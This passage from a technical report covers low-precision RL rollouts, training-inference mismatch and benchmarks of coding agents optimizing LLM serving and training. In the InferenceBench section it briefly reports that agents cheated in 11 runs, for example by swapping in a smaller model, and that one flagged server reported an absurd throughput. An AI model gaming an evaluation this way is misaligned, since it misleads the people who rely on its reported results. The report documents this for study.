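The scheduler can also keep slow environments from delaying the others. In some systems, all rollouts take their turns together, so each turn lasts as long as the slowest command. RollArt lets each rollout continue independently. In a test with artificial delays averaging 10 seconds per turn, this made steps 1.23 times as fast when the delays varied little and 2.27 times as fast when they varied a lot. In another test, Gao and colleagues started 432 environments to collect 256 rollouts and stopped the rest, which made the rollout phase 1.62 times as fast.

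## Low-precision rollouts and their effect on training

Storing numbers in fewer bits makes rollouts faster and lets a GPU run more of them at once. It also slightly changes the probabilities the inference engine samples from, so, unlike exact speculative decoding, it can change what the policy learns.

### Number formats and scaling factors

Most training code uses BF16, a 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. The exponent bits determine how large or small a number can be, and the fraction bits determine its precision. FP8 formats have half as many bits. The E4M3 version has four exponent bits and three fraction bits, so between 1 and 2 it can represent only multiples of an eighth. Rounding to the nearest multiple can change a number by about 6%, compared with 0.4% in BF16. The E5M2 version moves one bit from the fraction to the exponent, which raises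 the largest possible number from 448 to 57,344.

E4M3 rounds anything smaller than about 0.001 in magnitude to zero, which would erase many weights. To avoid this, the conversion, usually called quantization, divides each group of numbers by a scaling factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. The factor is the group's largest absolute value divided by 448. If the largest weight in a group is 0.05, a weight of 0.0005 becomes 4.48 after scaling, which rounds to 4.5 and converts back to 0.000502.

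Using a single scaling factor for a whole matrix is fast, but one unusually large value then leaves little precision for the others. *FP8-RL* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used one factor per block of 128 × 128 weights. MXFP8, a format that Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs support directly, has one factor for every 32 numbers but restricts each factor to a power of two.

An engine can quantize the weights, the activations (the intermediate results that pass between layers) and the KV cache. It quantizes the weights once after each update and the activations during every pass. The cache needs new scaling factors after each update, and calculating them took 2–3% of the step time in one of Qiu and colleagues' two implementations. Some layers are too sensitive to quantize. In *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell*, Zhang (2026) describes a run in which the engine quantized the output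 layer and every reward was zero for 20 steps, although the job finished without an error.

### Less memory traffic and more simultaneous rollouts

Numbers stored in fewer bits take less time to read from memory. In the earlier example of 64 answers from Llama-3-8B, each decode pass read 16 GB of weights and 34 GB of KV cache. FP8 weights alone would cut the total from 50 GB to 42 GB, making decode at most 1.19 times as fast. An FP8 cache alone would cut it to 33 GB, making decode at most about 1.5 times as fast. Using both would halve the total.

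FP8 also lets a GPU hold more rollouts at once. A 20,000-token answer from the same model needs 2.6 GB of cache in BF16. If nothing else took up memory, an 80 GB GPU could hold the weights and 24 such answers in BF16, or 54 in FP8.

Qiu and colleagues measured how much quantization sped up rollouts with Qwen3-8B on eight H100s, with answers of up to 20,000 tokens. Quantizing weights and activations sped up rollouts by about 20%, and quantizing only the KV cache sped them up by 38%. Using FP8 for weights, activations, cache and attention arithmetic sped them up by 44%. Quantizing the cache helped most because the BF16 engine kept running out of cache space and interrupting answers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, quantizing weights and activations alone sped up rollouts by 30–50%.

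If generation takes 70% of a step, the 20% gain allows 1.13 times as many runs and the 44% gain 1.27 times as many, provided the policy learns as much per step as before. Zhang trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on four B200 GPUs with MXFP8 for both rollouts and training. Generation time fell by 24% but step time by only 11%, because generation took 26% of the BF16 step. With Qwen3-8B, MXFP8 rollouts showed no clear speedup.

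### How low precision makes on-policy data off-policy

The problem arises even in synchronous training, where policy lag is zero:

1. The training code sends its latest weights to the inference engine, which rounds them.
2. The engine computes slightly different token probabilities from those of the training code and samples answers from its own distribution, *q*.
3. The training code computes its distribution, *p*, for the same answers and adjusts the weights as if the answers had come from *p*.

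The difference between *p* and *q* at the same weights is called the training-inference mismatch. It exists even when both sides use BF16, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, BF16 cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 258. GPUs usually add in higher precision, which makes real discrepancies much smaller, but they remain because the training code and the engine add in different orders. The engine's order can also change with the batch size, so the same prompt can produce different probabilities in different batches.

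Tiny differences add up over a long answer. Suppose the policy chooses between two tokens at every position. The training code gives each a probability of 50%, while the engine gives one 52% and the other 48%. The engine's log-probability is 0.0392 higher for the first token and 0.0408 lower for the second. The differences don't cancel, because the engine samples the first token more often. On average, the gap per token is

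$$0.52 \times 0.0392 - 0.48 \times 0.0408 = 0.0008$$

Over 10,000 tokens this comes to 8, so a typical answer is about 3,000 (*e*⁸) times as likely under the engine's distribution as under the training code's. Measured gaps per token are of a similar order. In Zhang's mixture-of-experts runs, answers averaged about 6,500 tokens, and the average gap per token was 0.0018 when the engine and the training code both used BF16 and 0.0045 when both used MXFP8. Over an average-length answer, these gaps compound to factors of about 100,000 and 4 trillion.

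The mismatch also biases individual updates. Suppose all continuations from some point in an answer are equally good. With samples from *p*, the updates for the possible next tokens cancel on average, so the policy doesn't change. With samples from *q*, they don't quite cancel, and the remainder moves the policy even though no token is better than another. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the policy moves towards the engine's distribution where the expected advantage is positive and away from it where the advantage is negative.

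Training-inference mismatch can ruin a run even without quantization. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, an inference engine whose token probabilities match the training code's exactly. In BF16 training of Qwen3-30B-A3B with vLLM as the inference engine, reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280. With VeXact, reward kept rising and reached 0.753.

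### FP8 rollouts in FP8-RL

Qiu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-8B with FP8 rollouts and BF16 training. With a correction called truncated importance weights (explained below), accuracy and reward closely followed those of the BF16 run. Without the correction, accuracy on AIME 2024 was noticeably lower.

Mixture-of-experts models are more sensitive to rounding errors. A router chooses which experts process each token, and a small rounding difference can change its choice, which then affects every later layer. Keeping the router in BF16 brought the mismatch between rollouts and training closer to that of BF16 rollouts, and raising the router to 32 bits gave little further improvement.

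In a longer comparison on 32 H100s, training Qwen3-30B-A3B in BF16 on FP8 rollouts failed despite the importance weights. The mismatch between rollouts and training grew throughout the run, then jumped around step 700, and accuracy collapsed. When both rollouts and training used FP8, accuracy stayed close to that of the BF16 run and reached between 55% and 60% on AIME 2024.

FP8 training can narrow the gap because the training code then rounds the weights too. If it uses the same scaling factors as the engine, both compute with identical weights, and only differences in activations and order of addition remain. Zhang found that an MXFP8 engine matched an MXFP8 trainer 16% more closely than a BF16 engine did. Another setup also used FP8 on both sides, but its engine and trainer computed their scaling factors differently, and it had twice the mismatch of the MXFP8 setup. BF16 on both sides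 was still the most consistent, with about a tenth of the matched MXFP8 setup's mismatch on the dense model.

FP8 training may not save time. Qiu and colleagues saw no significant speedup in the training stage. In Zhang's tests, FP8 added a fixed overhead to each micro-batch (the portion of a batch that a GPU processes at once), so it saved time only when micro-batches exceeded about 4,500 tokens. It also raised peak memory during training by 25% for the mixture-of-experts model.

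The choice of FP8 format also affects training stability. Qiu and colleagues' successful runs used E4M3 for the forward pass and E5M2, which has a wider range, for gradients. A run that used E4M3 throughout was stable for about 500 steps, then collapsed because some gradients were too large for the format.

### Entropy surges with FP8 training

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, found almost the opposite pattern with dense models. Training Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens, was stable with FP8 rollouts and BF16 training. With FP8 training, the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its output is, surged after about 100 steps, and a growing minority of answers were mostly garbled text.

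The failure of FP8 training to suppress garbled answers was traced to clipping. GRPO stops lowering a bad token's probability once the ratio of its new probability to its old one falls to 0.8. In FP8 training, both probabilities contain rounding errors, and the ratio's error was 1.7 to 2.9 times that of a single probability. If the true ratio is 0.85, a 7% error can reduce it to 0.79, and GRPO then stops lowering the token's probability too early. Most of the tokens affected in this way came from garbled answers.

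Lowering the limit from 0.8 to 0.6 prevented the surge but reduced rewards. Chen and colleagues' remedy is calibrated clipping, which runs the batch through the model in BF16 every 20 steps and adjusts the limits so that FP8 training clips about as many tokens as BF16 training would. The table shows average benchmark scores, with the effect of calibrated clipping after the arrow. The first two models were trained with GRPO and the third with DAPO.

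| Training precision | Rollouts | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | BF16 | 57.6 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
| BF16 | FP8 | 58.2 | 51.2 | 47.4 |
| FP8, one factor per matrix | FP8 | 46.1 → 55.9 | 49.1 → 51.1 | 35.7 → 47.9 |
| FP8, one factor per row | FP8 | 47.0 → 56.5 | 49.0 → 51.7 | 38.1 → 46.5 |
| FP8, one factor per block | FP8 | 54.1 → 58.6 | 50.8 → 53.4 | 41.6 → 47.4 |

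These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they may understate how unstable the uncorrected runs were. Calibrated clipping recovered most of the drop in scores, but the 14-billion-parameter model stayed 3.0 to 4.4 points below full BF16. The training stage was up to 50% faster with one factor per matrix. Using one factor per block gave the two GRPO models their best scores, but made the stage only 10–20% faster. The speed test left out the periodic BF16 passes.

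Unlike Chen and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained Qwen3-8B fully in FP8. One likely reason is that they made only one update per batch, while Chen and colleagues made four. With a single update, the old and current weights are identical when the update begins, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect. Neither study varied the number of updates, so this explanation is untested, but FP8 training is likely to cause more trouble with several updates per batch.

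### Rollouts in 4 bits

Blackwell GPUs can also multiply 4-bit numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format has only eight magnitudes (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6), and each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor.

*QUADS* (Zhuge, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 25-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model collapsed after about 150 steps when trained in BF16 with naive 4-bit rollouts. Activation errors caused most of the damage. The training code can round the weights exactly as the inference engine does, but the two compute slightly different activations even before rounding. QUADS therefore rounds the weights during training and has the engine partly correct its largest activation errors. With this method, the model scored 72.9 on average, compared with 73.2 for BF16 and 51.4 for the naive method. Decoding was about 16% faster than with FP8, a modest gain for the added complexity.

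Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, also quantized the KV cache to 4 bits. In one of their examples, an activation is 60.24 in training and 59.76 in the engine. The two values fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary and round to 72 and 48, so a gap of 0.48 grows to 24. TRACE records how the engine rounded and has the training code round the same way where possible. A complete record could reach 51 TB per step, so TRACE keeps only one bit per activation, plus scaling factors, for the deeper half of the layers.

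TRACE averaged 75.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compared with 74.9 for BF16 and 68.8 for QUADS under the same conditions. On three larger models, including one with 2.4 trillion parameters, its scores ranged from 0.4 points below BF16 to 1.8 points above. Two of those runs lasted only 50 steps, which is too short to rule out a later collapse.

The 5.4-times speedup over BF16 is for decoding 128,000-token outputs with the inference engine running on its own. The 35-billion-parameter model's training run limited answers to 32,000 tokens, so the capacity formula for such a run should not use the 5.4 figure. Recording and reusing the rounding made each step take 7.4% longer than with plain 4-bit rollouts.

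### Corrections and their costs

The usual correction is importance sampling, as for stale rollouts, with a truncated weight for each token:

$$w_t = \min\left(\frac{p_t}{q_t},\; C\right)$$

Each sampled token's weight is *p*/*q*, capped at *C*, where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the training code and the engine give the token with the same model parameters. *C* is usually 2. If *p* is 0.09 and *q* is 0.10, the weight is 0.9. If *p* is 0.30 and *q* is still 0.10, the ratio is 3, so the weight is capped at 2. Calculating the weight adds almost no computation when the training code already recomputes the log-probabilities.

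The cap introduces some bias but keeps extreme ratios from dominating the update. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that, for a trained mixture-of-experts model, exact weights make the bound on the gradient's error more than twenty times as large as it is with no correction. They propose a cap that is tighter for tokens the policy is more confident about. Any such weight corrects only for the choice of the next token, not for how likely the policy was to write the preceding text, so the differences that build up over a long answer remain.

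Another method, score centering, subtracts the drift. It requires the engine to return the probabilities of many candidate tokens at each position, 128 in Li and colleagues' tests. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps with an FP8 engine. Accuracy was 26.4% without correction, 43.2% with truncated weights and 46.5% with score centering. A BF16 engine also reached 46.5%. In Wang and colleagues' much harder test with 4-bit rollouts, combining centering with truncated weights prevented a collapse and scored 74.1, close to BF16's 74.9.

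A stricter method is to reject every answer whose total mismatch exceeds a threshold. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found that combining this with truncated weights came closest to the VeXact run in the tests with Qwen3-1.7B. However, the cluster has to generate answers before it can reject them, so a system that rejects 10% of its answers has to generate about 11% more to fill each batch.

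For mixture-of-experts models, router replay records which experts the inference engine used for each token and makes the training code use the same ones. This removes a major cause of extreme mismatch, but it doesn't correct rounding within the experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of 128 experts in each of 48 layers, so at one byte per choice, the record takes up 384 bytes per token. For 768 answers of 10,000 tokens, that is about 3 GB per step, far less than a complete record of 4-bit rounding.

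Batch-invariant kernels, GPU programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, make inference reproducible. VeXact combines them with the same model code for rollouts and training to eliminate the mismatch between the two. These kernels are slower because they give up optimizations that adapt to the batch size, so a team has to time them on its own workload. They also can't make FP8 rollouts agree with BF16 training. They are mainly useful for diagnosis, since a run that is stable with VeXact but unstable with the normal engine has a mismatch problem.

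### Warning signs

The first number to check is the average log-probability gap at step 1, before any update. A gap far above that of a BF16 run usually means a software fault. In one of Zhang's tests, the engine kept using old scaling factors after receiving new weights, and the gap was 7.2 instead of less than 0.01.

After that, in a typical failure, the gap grows first, then the gradient norm (the size of the update before any limit on it) rises, and then reward falls. It helps to plot the maximum gap as well as the average, because a few extreme tokens can cause most of the harm. Li and colleagues found that the part of the gap caused by arithmetic stayed roughly constant, but their runs lasted only 40 steps. *AIS* (2026) reports that the gap grew steadily during training with quantized rollouts, as it did before training crashed in Qiu and colleagues' work.

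Some failures follow a different order. In Qiu and colleagues' all-E4M3 run, the gradient norm jumped from about 0.3 to 1.75 at about the same time as the gap and the entropy. Chen and colleagues' FP8 runs had a high share of clipped tokens and rising entropy. The VeXact study describes a GRPO run with BF16 and vLLM in which reward fell from 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, before the gradient norm spiked. The KL divergence between the old and the updated policy, another common warning signal, stayed flat because the training code computed both sets of probabilities.

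A team should therefore run a BF16 control with the same prompts and settings. If the low-precision run's gap keeps growing relative to the control's, or its reward falls behind, the team should return to higher precision and restart from a checkpoint saved before the divergence, because later weights contain the biased updates. A sensible order is to restore the router and output layer to BF16, then move from 4 bits to FP8, and finally use BF16 for all rollouts.

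Low-precision rollouts are less risky in short ablations than in full runs, since an 80-step experiment ends long before a collapse at step 700. But they can still distort what an experiment measures. Over 60 steps, entropy fell by 49% in Zhang's BF16 run with Qwen3-8B and by 4% in the MXFP8 run, although accuracy was nearly the same. An experiment on exploration should therefore use BF16.

Failed runs also reduce the gain in capacity. If FP8 lets a cluster do 1.27 times as many runs, this gain disappears once about 21% of them collapse near the end and the team has to repeat them.

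## How well coding agents optimize inference and training systems

Speeding up rollouts takes engineering work, including choosing a draft length, dividing the GPUs, finding out which layers tolerate FP8 and fixing whatever breaks. Coding agents, language models that edit files, run commands and read the results, can now do some of this work. Three benchmarks from 2026 measured how much faster agents could make a serving or training system. None of them reports a speedup for rollouts alone, so a team has to interpret the results before using them to estimate how many experiments a cluster can run.

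### Tuning a server in two hours

*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave each agent one H100, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and two hours to deliver a working inference server and make it as fast as it could. The agent got no starter code, but it had internet access and could install an existing engine such as vLLM or write its own.

Two of the four scenarios sent one request at a time. One measured the time until the first token of an answer to a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, which depends mainly on prefill. The other measured the time per token in answers of about 8,000 tokens, which depends on decode. A throughput scenario sent up to 64 requests at once and counted how many the server completed per second. The last scenario sent four requests at a time and combined all three measures.

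Each server had to reach at least 95% of the original model's accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions. A separate AI agent also inspected every run for cheating, such as swapping in a smaller model. A run that failed either check or left no working server counted as no speedup. Yeon and colleagues tested 15 agent configurations three times in each scenario, for a total of 180 runs. The newest models tested, such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, date from the first half of 2026.

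For comparison, they measured common engines with default settings and ran simple parameter searches. Each search tries combinations of vLLM's documented settings for two hours and keeps the best. Random search picks combinations at random, while SMAC uses earlier results to choose the next one. The table shows speedups over a simple PyTorch server, with the geometric mean of the four scenarios in the first column.

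| Method | Overall | First token | Time per token | 64 requests | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC search | 11.53 | 4.37 | 15.23 | 46.70 | 5.69 |
| Random search | 10.20 | 4.21 | 11.34 | 41.81 | 5.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best agent | 8.08 | 3.47 | 12.03 | 33.93 | 3.01 |
| GLM-5, the next best | 6.20 | 3.44 | 4.45 | 26.36 | 3.66 |
| vLLM, default settings | 4.05 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 48.69 | 1.96 |
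| SGLang, default settings | 3.92 | 1.22 | 1.77 | 51.12 | 2.14 |

Random search beat every agent overall. The speedups look large because the baseline is a slow PyTorch server. Compared with default vLLM, the best agent's overall speedup was 2x.

The 64-request scenario is the closest to a rollout phase, where total throughput matters much more than the speed of any one answer. In that scenario, every agent's average after two hours of work was below that of vLLM with its default settings. Failed runs explain only part of the shortfall. When Yeon and colleagues scored each run by the best valid configuration it had measured at any point, the best agent still reached only 37.2.

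Parameter search within vLLM didn't help much here either. SMAC reached 46.7 against the default's 48.7, a difference within the measurement error, so vLLM's defaults already suit this kind of load. When the search also covered other engines, the best result was 89.0, or 1.8 times default vLLM. That is a large gain for a method that involves no new code, although it was measured with a small model on one GPU and answers of about 1,000 tokens.

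### Why the search won

The agents knew the relevant techniques. Quantization came up in 96% of transcripts and speculative decoding in 84%. But 169 of 180 runs ended with a vLLM server, and the median run tried only one combination of non-default settings. Agents left those settings unchanged in 81% of server restarts, which suggests they were recovering from crashes rather than comparing alternatives.

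Agents also lost good configurations after finding them. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.89 overall with the servers it delivered, but would have scored 7.77 with the best ones it had measured during its runs. Only 117 runs, or 65%, passed both checks. Of the others, 34 failed or didn't finish the accuracy test, 18 had no working server at the end, and the inspecting agent flagged 11 for cheating.

One of the flagged servers reported 118 million tokens per second. An accuracy test alone would have accepted it, because it got 122 answers correct and the threshold was 121.6.

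Better instructions helped more than extra time. Yeon and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told agents to measure a baseline, change one variable per experiment, log every result and keep the last 15 minutes for validation. With this prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 11 of 12 runs instead of 5, and its overall speedup rose from 2.25 to 8.61. GPT-5.4 had already passed 10 of 12 runs, and its speedup rose only from 5.08 to 5.51. Giving Claude Opus 4.5 eight hours instead of two lowered its speedup from 3.37 to 3.24, partly because more of its final servers were broken or invalid.

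The type of model being served also mattered. GPT-5.4 passed only 5 of 12 runs when it had to serve DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, and it passed none in the 64-request scenario. Many reinforcement-learning runs now train mixture-of-experts models.

### Building a serving system in eight hours

*ServerBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder task. Each agent had eight hours, without internet access, to turn a minimal server that handles one request at a time into a complete serving system. The benchmark used three deployments, each with its own language model and one or two L40 GPUs.

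The workload was a set of recorded coding-agent sessions. Each request in a session extends the text of the previous one and can't start until the previous answer is complete. Some sessions also branch into several subagents. In these ways, the workload resembles agentic rollouts more closely than a stream of unrelated prompts does.

The score is the value of the tokens served, at fixed prices, divided by the cost of the GPUs. For example, a system that serves $3.65 worth of tokens on $0.83 worth of GPU time scores 4.40. A request counts only if it meets two targets, one for how soon the first token arrives and one for how fast the rest follow. Zhong and colleagues based both targets on the slowest tenth of requests on a well-configured SGLang server. The agent decides how many sessions its system should accept at once.

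After the eight hours, they rebuilt each system from scratch, ran it for 30 minutes on new sessions and checked its outputs against the original model. Of 33 runs, 22 produced a system that passed, and 13 of those scored higher than the better of the vLLM and SGLang baselines. The table gives the scores of four of the 11 models:

| Deployment | Best baseline | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
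|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma E4B, one GPU | 0.61 | 2.47 | 2.97 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, two GPUs | 1.62 | 4.40 | 4.34 | 3.18 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.8 27B in 4 bits, two GPUs | 1.47 | 2.64 | 2.01 | 1.48 | 0.62 |

Only Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline in all three deployments, and Astra barely beat it with the largest model. GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never produced a system that passed.

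These agents did much better against standard engines than the agents in InferenceBench did, probably in large part because the models were newer. Given the same task and the same eight hours with Qwen3.5 9B, Opus 5 scored 1.16 and Opus 5.5 scored 4.40. Most pairs of agent and deployment had only one run, so the exact differences are uncertain.

### What the latency targets reward

The latency targets make sense for a service with people waiting for answers. During a rollout phase, nobody is waiting for the first token, so the time to finish the whole batch matters instead.

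This changes which system is best. With Qwen3.5 9B, Sonnet 5.5's system served tokens worth 6.42 times the GPU cost, compared with 5.56 for Opus 5.5's. Opus 5.5 still got the higher score because more of its requests met the targets. Opus 5.5 also tried running 20 sessions at once, which produced more in total, but only 64% of the value arrived on time, so it went back to 16. For rollouts, 20 would probably have been the better choice.

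Part of the improvement over time also came from responding on time more often. Zhong and colleagues compared an early and a late version of Opus 5.5's system at the same load, on two sets of sessions. The late version scored 1.35 and 1.15 times as high, but the total value of its tokens was only 1.11 and 1.07 times as high. That total doesn't measure generation speed either, because an input token counts at full value even when the server takes it from a cache.

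The baselines are also a poor guide to rollout performance. Both standard engines ran Qwen3.5 9B one session at a time, whereas a rollout system would run as many sessions at once as the GPUs could handle. A score 2.7 times the baseline's therefore doesn't mean an agent can make a busy vLLM server 2.7 times as fast.

### Mistakes in testing

The ServerBench runs are more useful for showing where agents go wrong, because a team that lets an agent modify its rollout engine can expect similar errors. Many of the errors in those runs came from tests that didn't resemble the real workload.

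Opus 5 tried a form of n-gram drafting, measured no benefit on random text and dropped it. Opus 5.5 also saw no benefit at first, but it then tested drafting on 60 real answers from the workload, found that the engine accepted more than two tokens per step, and adopted it. Zhong and colleagues had Opus 5 continue twice from one of its earlier versions, once with measurements from its own real answers and once without. Opus 5 adopted drafting only in the run with the measurements, and the system from that run scored 1.13 and 1.31 times as high as the other on two sets of sessions.

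Short tests gave misleadingly high scores. When Zhong and colleagues scored only the first five minutes of a replay, the average result was 1.42 to 1.70 times the 30-minute score, depending on the deployment. In one run, Opus 5.5 chose to accept 16 sessions at once after a 15-minute test scored 2.99, but the final score was 0.48. The sessions in the test happened to start with unusually little parallel work. The agent could have discovered this by examining the workload generator for a few seconds on a CPU.

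Other systems broke under conditions that the agent hadn't tried. Kimi K3 wrote a prefix cache that worked the first time it stored a piece of text and crashed when it stored the same text again. GRPO sends each prompt many times, so this fault would probably stop a run almost at once. The timed replays fix the length of every answer, so they don't test whether a server stops where the policy ends its answer, as a rollout requires. Only 5 of the 33 submissions had a recorded test of natural stopping under load or with long contexts. A server that cuts answers off or lets them run on would change the training data without producing an error message.

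### Starting from a production recipe

Of the three benchmarks, only *RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) includes reinforcement learning. It has 16 inference tasks, such as serving text or generating video, and four training tasks. The tasks run on one to 32 Nvidia GPUs or Huawei Ascend chips. Agents start from the official recipe for the engine or training framework, a more demanding baseline than a plain PyTorch server, and have eight hours to change anything from launch settings to GPU kernels. For the inference tasks, they also get written guidance on how to find bottlenecks and test changes.

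A separate job then applies the agent's changes to a clean copy of the system and measures its end-to-end speed. The speedup counts only if the system passes a quality test. For text models, the test is a set of questions, and for training, it mainly compares losses and gradients with those of the original system.

| Agent's model | Results above 1.10 | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33 |
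| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21 |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13 |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09 |

In total, 86 of 130 results (66.2%) were more than 1.10 times as fast as the recipe. Opus 5.5 has only ten results because its API rejected requests in the other ten tasks under Anthropic's safety policy. Astra and Opus 5.5 each took about three and a half hours on average, less than half the time allowed.

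Each model attempted each task once, so small differences between models mean little. Wu and colleagues examined every submission and found no new optimization in 7 of the 86 fast ones. Because they measured the baselines in advance, those seven speedups could come from variation between measurements rather than the agents' work.

Some kinds of change succeeded far more often than others. Of 23 submissions that added or adjusted speculative decoding, 22 were more than 1.10 times as fast. So were all 15 with specialized matrix-multiplication code, and 31 of 35 that changed compilation or the recording and replaying of GPU operations. Changes specific to training did worse. Only 7 of 14 submissions that altered how training uses memory passed that threshold, and only 1 of 7 that adjusted micro-batch size. Most submissions combined several changes, so these counts don't show how much each change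 contributed.

### The two GRPO tasks

Two of the four training tasks use GRPO, each on a single machine with eight H20 GPUs. The text task trains Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics, and the vision-language task trains Qwen3-VL-8B on geometry. Each step uses 512 prompts, with eight answers per prompt in the text task and five in the vision-language task. The timed step includes everything from copying the weights to the last update, so a speedup on either task would directly equal the capacity multiplier *M*.

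The paper gives a calculated upper limit on the speedup for each training task, but not the speedups that agents achieved on these two tasks. To calculate the limits, Wu and colleagues estimated how long each operation would take if the hardware ran at its specified speed, and added up the times.

| Training task | Original steps per hour | Calculated limit | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
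| Text GRPO | 5.89 | 16.16 | 2.7 |
| Vision-language GRPO | 4.51 | 7.38 | 1.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1,472 | 2,228 | 1.5 |
| Distillation from a larger model | 53.8 | 78.8 | 1.5 |

At the estimated limits, a text GRPO step would take 3.7 minutes instead of 10.2, and a vision-language step would take 8.1 minutes instead of 13.3. Real systems rarely get close to such limits, though the scoring rules allow for a submission that exceeds an estimated limit.

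The median speedup over all 20 tasks is a poor guide to training because some tasks start much further than others from the calculated limit of what the hardware can do. In eight of the ten text-serving tasks, that limit is more than three times the original speed. Opus 5.5 achieved its 6.1-fold speedup on a model that generates text by diffusion, starting from a recipe that ran at 14% of its limit. The vision-language GRPO recipe already runs at 61% of its limit, so an agent would have to reach 82% of the limit to make it 1.33 times as fast.

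Two of the 13 scored submissions for the GRPO tasks received zero because they didn't pass the quality test. GLM-5.3 wrote one for the text task, and DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the other for the vision-language task. A third failure came from supervised fine-tuning, where Qwen3.8-Max made training 1.25 times as fast but got no credit. Across the benchmark, 3 of 26 training results didn't have a passing quality test, compared with 1 of 104 inference results. The numbers are small and the tests differ, but agents seem more likely to unknowingly damage a training system than a serving system.

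Wu and colleagues describe only a few GRPO changes, mostly to the work around generation. Kimi K3 prepared images and training examples in parallel and kept the reference model's weights in GPU memory between steps. GLM-5.3 sent the five answers to each prompt to the engine as a group. These improvements are closer to the scheduling work described earlier than to speeding up decoding.

The choice of GPU also limits how well the task results apply to other teams. H20s have much less arithmetic capacity than H800s or H100s, so on H20s training probably takes a larger share of each step and faster generation helps less.

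### Why serving speedups don't carry over to rollouts

Astra's median of 1.33 comes from serving tasks, which differ from rollouts in several ways. Most of the differences make 1.33 too high a value for *S*, the speedup of generation, in the capacity formula.

Batch size matters most. The text-serving tasks send one to four requests at a time, the kind of light load at which speculative decoding helps most. A text GRPO step in the same benchmark needs 4,096 answers from eight GPUs, or 512 per GPU. The high success rate of speculative decoding in the serving tasks is therefore weak evidence of how well it would work under the heavier GRPO load.

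Serving tasks also use fixed weights. An agent can rearrange the weights once into a layout that the GPU reads faster, or choose speculative-decoding settings that suit one model. In training, the system would have to redo this work as the policy changes.

The serving tasks also use a temperature close to zero, which makes drafting easier, while the GRPO tasks use a temperature of 1. The serving prompts are artificial token sequences with realistic lengths and repetition, so the answers may be easier or harder to draft than real reasoning.

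Finally, a serving system passes the test if it answers enough questions correctly, so an agent optimizing for that test has no reason to avoid low-precision changes that increase the training-inference mismatch.

### What a speedup of 1.33 would be worth

If an agent made rollouts 1.33 times as fast in synchronous training, the capacity formula would give 1.14 times as many runs when generation takes 50% of the step, 1.21 times as many at 70% and 1.29 times as many at 90%.

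In the RL-Zero example, generation would fall from 100.0 to 75.2 seconds and the whole step from 151.2 to 126.4 seconds. The 1,024-GPU cluster could then complete about 656 runs in thirty days instead of 548. To make the whole step 1.33 times as fast, the agent would have to make generation 1.6 times as fast.

The gain also depends on which optimizations the team already uses. With speculative decoding in place, generation takes only 53% of the RL-Zero step, and a further generation speedup of 1.33 would allow 1.15 times as many runs. If the agent's speedup came from adding speculative decoding, this team would gain nothing from it.

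A cautious estimate would therefore use a multiplier of 1.0 until the team has measured the agent's contribution on its own training steps. The benchmark results make an improvement plausible, especially for a team that still uses an unmodified recipe, but they don't show how large it would be.

### People working with agents

In practice, engineers usually work with agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study of such work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked people to speed up a fine-tuning script and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they reached that level 1.8 times as fast.

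The 1.8 figure measures the engineers' time, not the script's speed, so it can't serve as *S* or *M*. It also compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either one helps compared with working alone. It is consistent with the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 in ServerBench, since in both cases a newer model made a large difference on the same task. Results from early 2026 probably understate what current agents can do.

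Two other benchmarks cover larger and smaller serving tasks. Wu and colleagues describe VibeServe, in which agents write a whole serving program for one model, one type of hardware and one workload. In ISO-Bench, agents make small changes to vLLM and SGLang, which are compared with changes written by expert programmers. Yeon and colleagues count ISO-Bench among the benchmarks in which agents quickly settled on familiar solutions instead of running different experiments.

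### When to use an agent and when to use a search

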